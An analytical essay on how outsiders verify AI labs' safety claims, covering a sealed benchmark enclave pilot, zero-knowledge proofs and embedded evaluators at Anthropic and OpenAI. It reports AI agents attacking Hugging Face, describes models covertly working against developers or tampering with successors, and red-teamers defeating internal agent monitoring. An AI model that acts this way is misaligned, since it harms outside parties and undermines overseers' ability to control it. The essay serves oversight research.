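The most serious problem is that the approved list didn't cover all of Gemini's code. Some of the code used Google's own operations, and rewriting it with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The list was supposed to guarantee that hidden code couldn't leak the questions, so for the code it didn't cover, AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other restrictions and Google's assurances.

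The enclave's operating system is another weak point. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but they can't reproduce an individual build because each one requires Google's private signing keys.

Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report. If Google had wanted to deceive AVERI, it could in principle have vouched for software that wasn't running. Other arrangements avoid this risk. The experiments in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combined an Intel processor with an H100 but used Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation tools. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the computer.

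All 30 people credited with the technical report belong to participating organisations, and 15 list Google as an affiliation. They are frank about the weaknesses, which counts in the report's favour, but an independent security team should try to break the system before anyone relies on it for more sensitive tests.

Even with these gaps, the pilot is better than relying on a contract. A lab is most likely to contaminate a benchmark by accident, for example when prompts stay in ordinary logs that someone later uses for training. The enclave makes such accidents much less likely. It offers less protection against a company that sets out to cheat, although that company would have to deceive its partners and risk discovery.

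### What a sealed test leaves unproved

The main benefit of keeping the questions secret is that an evaluator can reuse them on the next model, which makes comparisons over time more trustworthy. An outsider still has other things to check before relying on the score.

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model. Google chose which weights to send, and a company could send a more cautious version than the one it sells, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena. Hashing the weights wouldn't solve this, because customers can't hash the model behind a commercial service. The evaluator could ask both versions some harmless questions and compare the answers, which would probably expose a large difference but could easily miss a small one. A stronger solution would be to run the commercial service in an enclave too,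 so that anyone could compare the two hashes.

An enclave keeps a test secure, but it doesn't ensure that the test elicits what the model can do. Good testers often change their prompts and tools after seeing what a model does, and they will probably try fewer things if both sides must approve each code change. Using a single GPU also limits how much computing they can do. Weak elicitation matters most in tests like these, where a lab benefits if the model produces little harmful content. But an enclave could in principle let evaluators run code that examines a model's internal calculations without giving them the weights. Labs seldom let outsiders do that, and it would be an advantage over testing through a company's service.

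The secret questions may also be flawed, and secrecy makes flaws harder to discover. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read them. Google can't read AVERI's prompts or see how AVERI graded the answers, so it can't point out an ambiguous question or a wrong grade. A third party could review a sample of the prompts and grades, or the evaluator could publish the questions after retiring them.

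The name "double-blind" also suggests a safeguard that the pilot didn't have. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who got the drug, so their expectations can't affect the results. AVERI's staff knew that they were grading Gemini's answers, and Google knew that AVERI was testing its model. The pilot only kept each side's property (the model or the questions) hidden from the other. Trask and colleagues also call this "mutual secrecy", which is more accurate. AVERI could make the grading blind in the medical sense by mixing unlabelled answers from several models, much as the CASP contest hides the groups' names from its assessors.

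### Alternatives to an enclave

The simplest alternative is for both sides to trust the same third party. In August 2026, NIST began testing volunteered models on hidden data in its own isolated environment. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This approach needs no special cryptography, but a company has to be willing to submit its model.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. The lab publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that ties the lab to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the model's answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If a program does the grading, the lab can prove the final score in the same way.

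The obstacle is that proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. In 2024 a research system called zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, a run that a GPU can complete in about a second. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers would take about 250 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. An enclave that slows the model by 5% adds far less computing time.

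These proofs also keep the model secret but normally not the questions, because the lab has to run the model on the questions to produce a proof. The method is therefore a poor substitute for the August pilot, but it could help with the swapped-model problem. If a lab proved that a random sample of its customers' answers came from the same committed weights as its test scores, outsiders would have good evidence that it was selling the model it had tested.

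## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

An enclave can protect a test, but it doesn't reveal how the lab trained the model, what the model did while only staff were using it, or which worrying results are missing from the system card. An outsider has to investigate inside the lab to learn those things. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, on very different terms, to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company.

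### Four levels of access

| Access | What an assessor can check | What the assessor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | What the released product does | The lab's account of how the model behaves without safeguards |
| A finished model, before release | Dangerous abilities, while the lab can still delay the release | The lab's account of everything that happened during training |
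| The lab's private risk report | Whether the evidence in it supports the lab's conclusion | That the lab chose and summarised the evidence fairly |
| Embedding, with access close to that of staff | Training runs, logs, internal use and what employees think | That nobody is hiding anything important |

Epoch AI used the first kind of access when it reran GPQA. METR's *Updates*, a list of the evaluator's publications, includes tests that used the second kind, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For a 2025 review that used the third kind, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

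Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of a model, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo cites an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

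Some outside evaluators get deep access to one system for a short time. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and in October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. The company's own engineers can verify such a finding by repeating the attack.

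### How METR took apart a staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that argument using unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers.

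The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If each of the 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have ticked that box. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

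Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of employees counted as worried.

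Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never given a direct answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because the company had counted a missing response as a no. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered the mistake.

METR also disputed the logic of Anthropic's argument, which had ruled out only full automation. AI that can't fully automate research might still speed it up enormously, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction.

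Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based that view largely on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR expected Anthropic to make two small changes in response, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed these changes and dropped two complaints. The survey remained as weak as before. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

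The next risk report, from August 2026, shows more clearly what private access adds. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

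METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), wanted the evaluators to verify that companies kept their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess training as well as finished models. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's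 chief executive, made a similar promise.

The same month, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to some:

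| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

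### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions.

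*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms under which six METR researchers work inside Anthropic. They get company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

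That is a big change from the February review, which Anthropic could have blocked outright. The company still had a veto over a lighter review that METR published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the private report, under terms they had agreed earlier. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025, none of the companies had promised not to suppress evaluators' reports.

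METR published the first large product of its deeper access on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

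METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

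Readers can't check that last guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

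For this assessment, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, a much broader power than redacting only the categories it described in October. The work began in August, so it may have been done under older terms. METR's next assessment will be a better test of the new terms.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with those of the evaluators.

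| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
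| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internals, which its researchers analyse with Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and OpenAI also intends to have it assess the company's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its arrangement unusually clearly. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only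 internally. Outsiders most need an embedded evaluator for those models, since nobody else can test them. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee mentions in conversation that, for example, a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

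The rule has a sensible purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence that makes embedding worthwhile. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing". Von Arx also objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list.

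### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. But he argues that they don't give evaluators the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The company did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that it is retreating from that promise.

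OpenAI's own description supports him. The company writes that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the needs of the evaluation. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, replied to critics that assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but assessors need permission to talk to each other, and employees usually don't.

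OpenAI defended itself better in its statement to NPR, saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If that happens, the pilots will look like a cautious start, but the promise of deeper relationships is so far unfulfilled.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

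By then, a list of conditions had existed for only two months. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. It sets five conditions, shown here beside the two companies' arrangements.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their own reports, and have no other significant business with the company or pay that depends on their findings | METR took no payment for its November assessment, and Anthropic can't veto reports under the new terms | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff. Goodfire is a doubtful case |
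| The company embeds several organisations with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in discussion | Four organisations, all working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring |
| Evaluators can publish findings and evidence, with redactions only for critical interests, and can speak freely to the board | METR can criticise redactions, but lost most of its best evidence to them in November | Broader redactions, and limits on reporting conversations or internal models. Transluce can go directly to a board committee |
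| Evaluators have protection from retaliation and secure funding | METR has large funding commitments of its own, but Anthropic can end its access | Transluce can take disputes to the board committee, but OpenAI decides what it may see |
| Access equals that of senior staff doing similar work, including private conversations | Close to this, by Anthropic's account | Well short of this |

Goodfire's independence is doubtful because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward for an evaluator to judge a company that might buy it.

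Anthropic comes closer to the conditions overall, mainly because of the access it gives and its promise not to veto reports, though OpenAI has the clearer published route to its board. This compares a finished assessment at Anthropic with plans at OpenAI, and OpenAI's evaluators may publish more than METR could.

The letter permits redactions that protect intellectual property. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the evidence would help competitors, which arguably falls under that exception. So a company could meet the Forum's condition and still give the public very little evidence for its conclusion.

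### Access without evidence

This worry motivates Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The title fairly summarizes METR's problem in November, when it had access but most of the evidence stayed inside Anthropic.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks it is too early for companies and governments to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to check it. Labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The companies that hire auditors by 31 December will face this difficulty. An auditor can confirm that a lab followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure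 was good enough.

Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement calls. Other companies could copy safety methods that work, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an attempt at this. It included a methods appendix without the prompts or code, so outsiders could assess the reasoning but not reproduce the analysis.

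METR's November assessment came out six weeks after Cotra's essay and fell well short of that standard, because of Anthropic's choice, not METR's. Publishing with a clear list of redactions, as METR did, seems better than withholding a conclusion when the main evidence for it can't be shown, as long as readers treat the result as an informed opinion. Under a rule much like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers, METR would have withheld its conclusion, and the public would not have learned that METR thinks Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

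### Doubts about the evaluators

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, the essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

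METR's reviews are some evidence that friendly relations with Anthropic haven't made it uncritical. It said publicly that the company had miscounted a survey, probably needed better evidence, and may have crossed a warning threshold. But it agreed both times that the risk was low. An honest reviewer of a fairly safe company would have done the same, and so might a friendly reviewer who was willing to criticise the details.

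The complaint about staffing is stronger. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person, on a question about which Anthropic's own researchers are very uncertain. The labs also rely on the same few organisations. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both. The Forum's letter has a similar problem, because its signatories include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which now have embedding arrangements. They signed in a personal capacity, and their conditions are reasonable, but evaluators have an interest in a rule that every company should embed evaluators.

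Gyges points out that METR lacks a bank regulator's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its regulator. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it can't do this kind of work without access from labs. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften its wording even if no lab threatens it. There is no public evidence that METR has done so, though outsiders would have trouble finding any.

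Evaluators also make mistakes, and deeper access makes these more serious. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and run up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A team with the training secrets of two rival labs would be a much more attractive target. METR had also started checking whether AI agents had broken into anyone else's systems during its evaluations, and a first scan found no evidence that they had.

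### Checking a confidential judgement

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November assessment led many people to expect faster progress (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). They were relying on METR's judgement of documents they will probably never see.

A company's board committee can read the full evidence behind an outside evaluation, as OpenAI's will for Transluce's work. This protects the company from a careless evaluator and may force directors to face bad news. It does less for the public, because the committee is part of the company being evaluated.

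A second evaluator would be a better check. If Anthropic gave another organisation the same internal data and question, without showing it METR's answer, agreement between the two would be good evidence for that answer. This would resemble how the team in Leeds tested the hospital in Lyon. OpenAI's four pilots don't provide this check, because the organisations are mostly investigating different things. The Forum asks companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other, but those disagreements are useful only if the evaluators have looked at the same evidence. The second team would also need to come from outside the small circle that trained the first, or the two might share assumptions.

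Later results can test some of the conclusions. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, its 2027 releases should stay well ahead of the old trend on benchmarks that other people run. But later scores won't show whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration. A judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low is even harder to test, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if the risk had been 5%.
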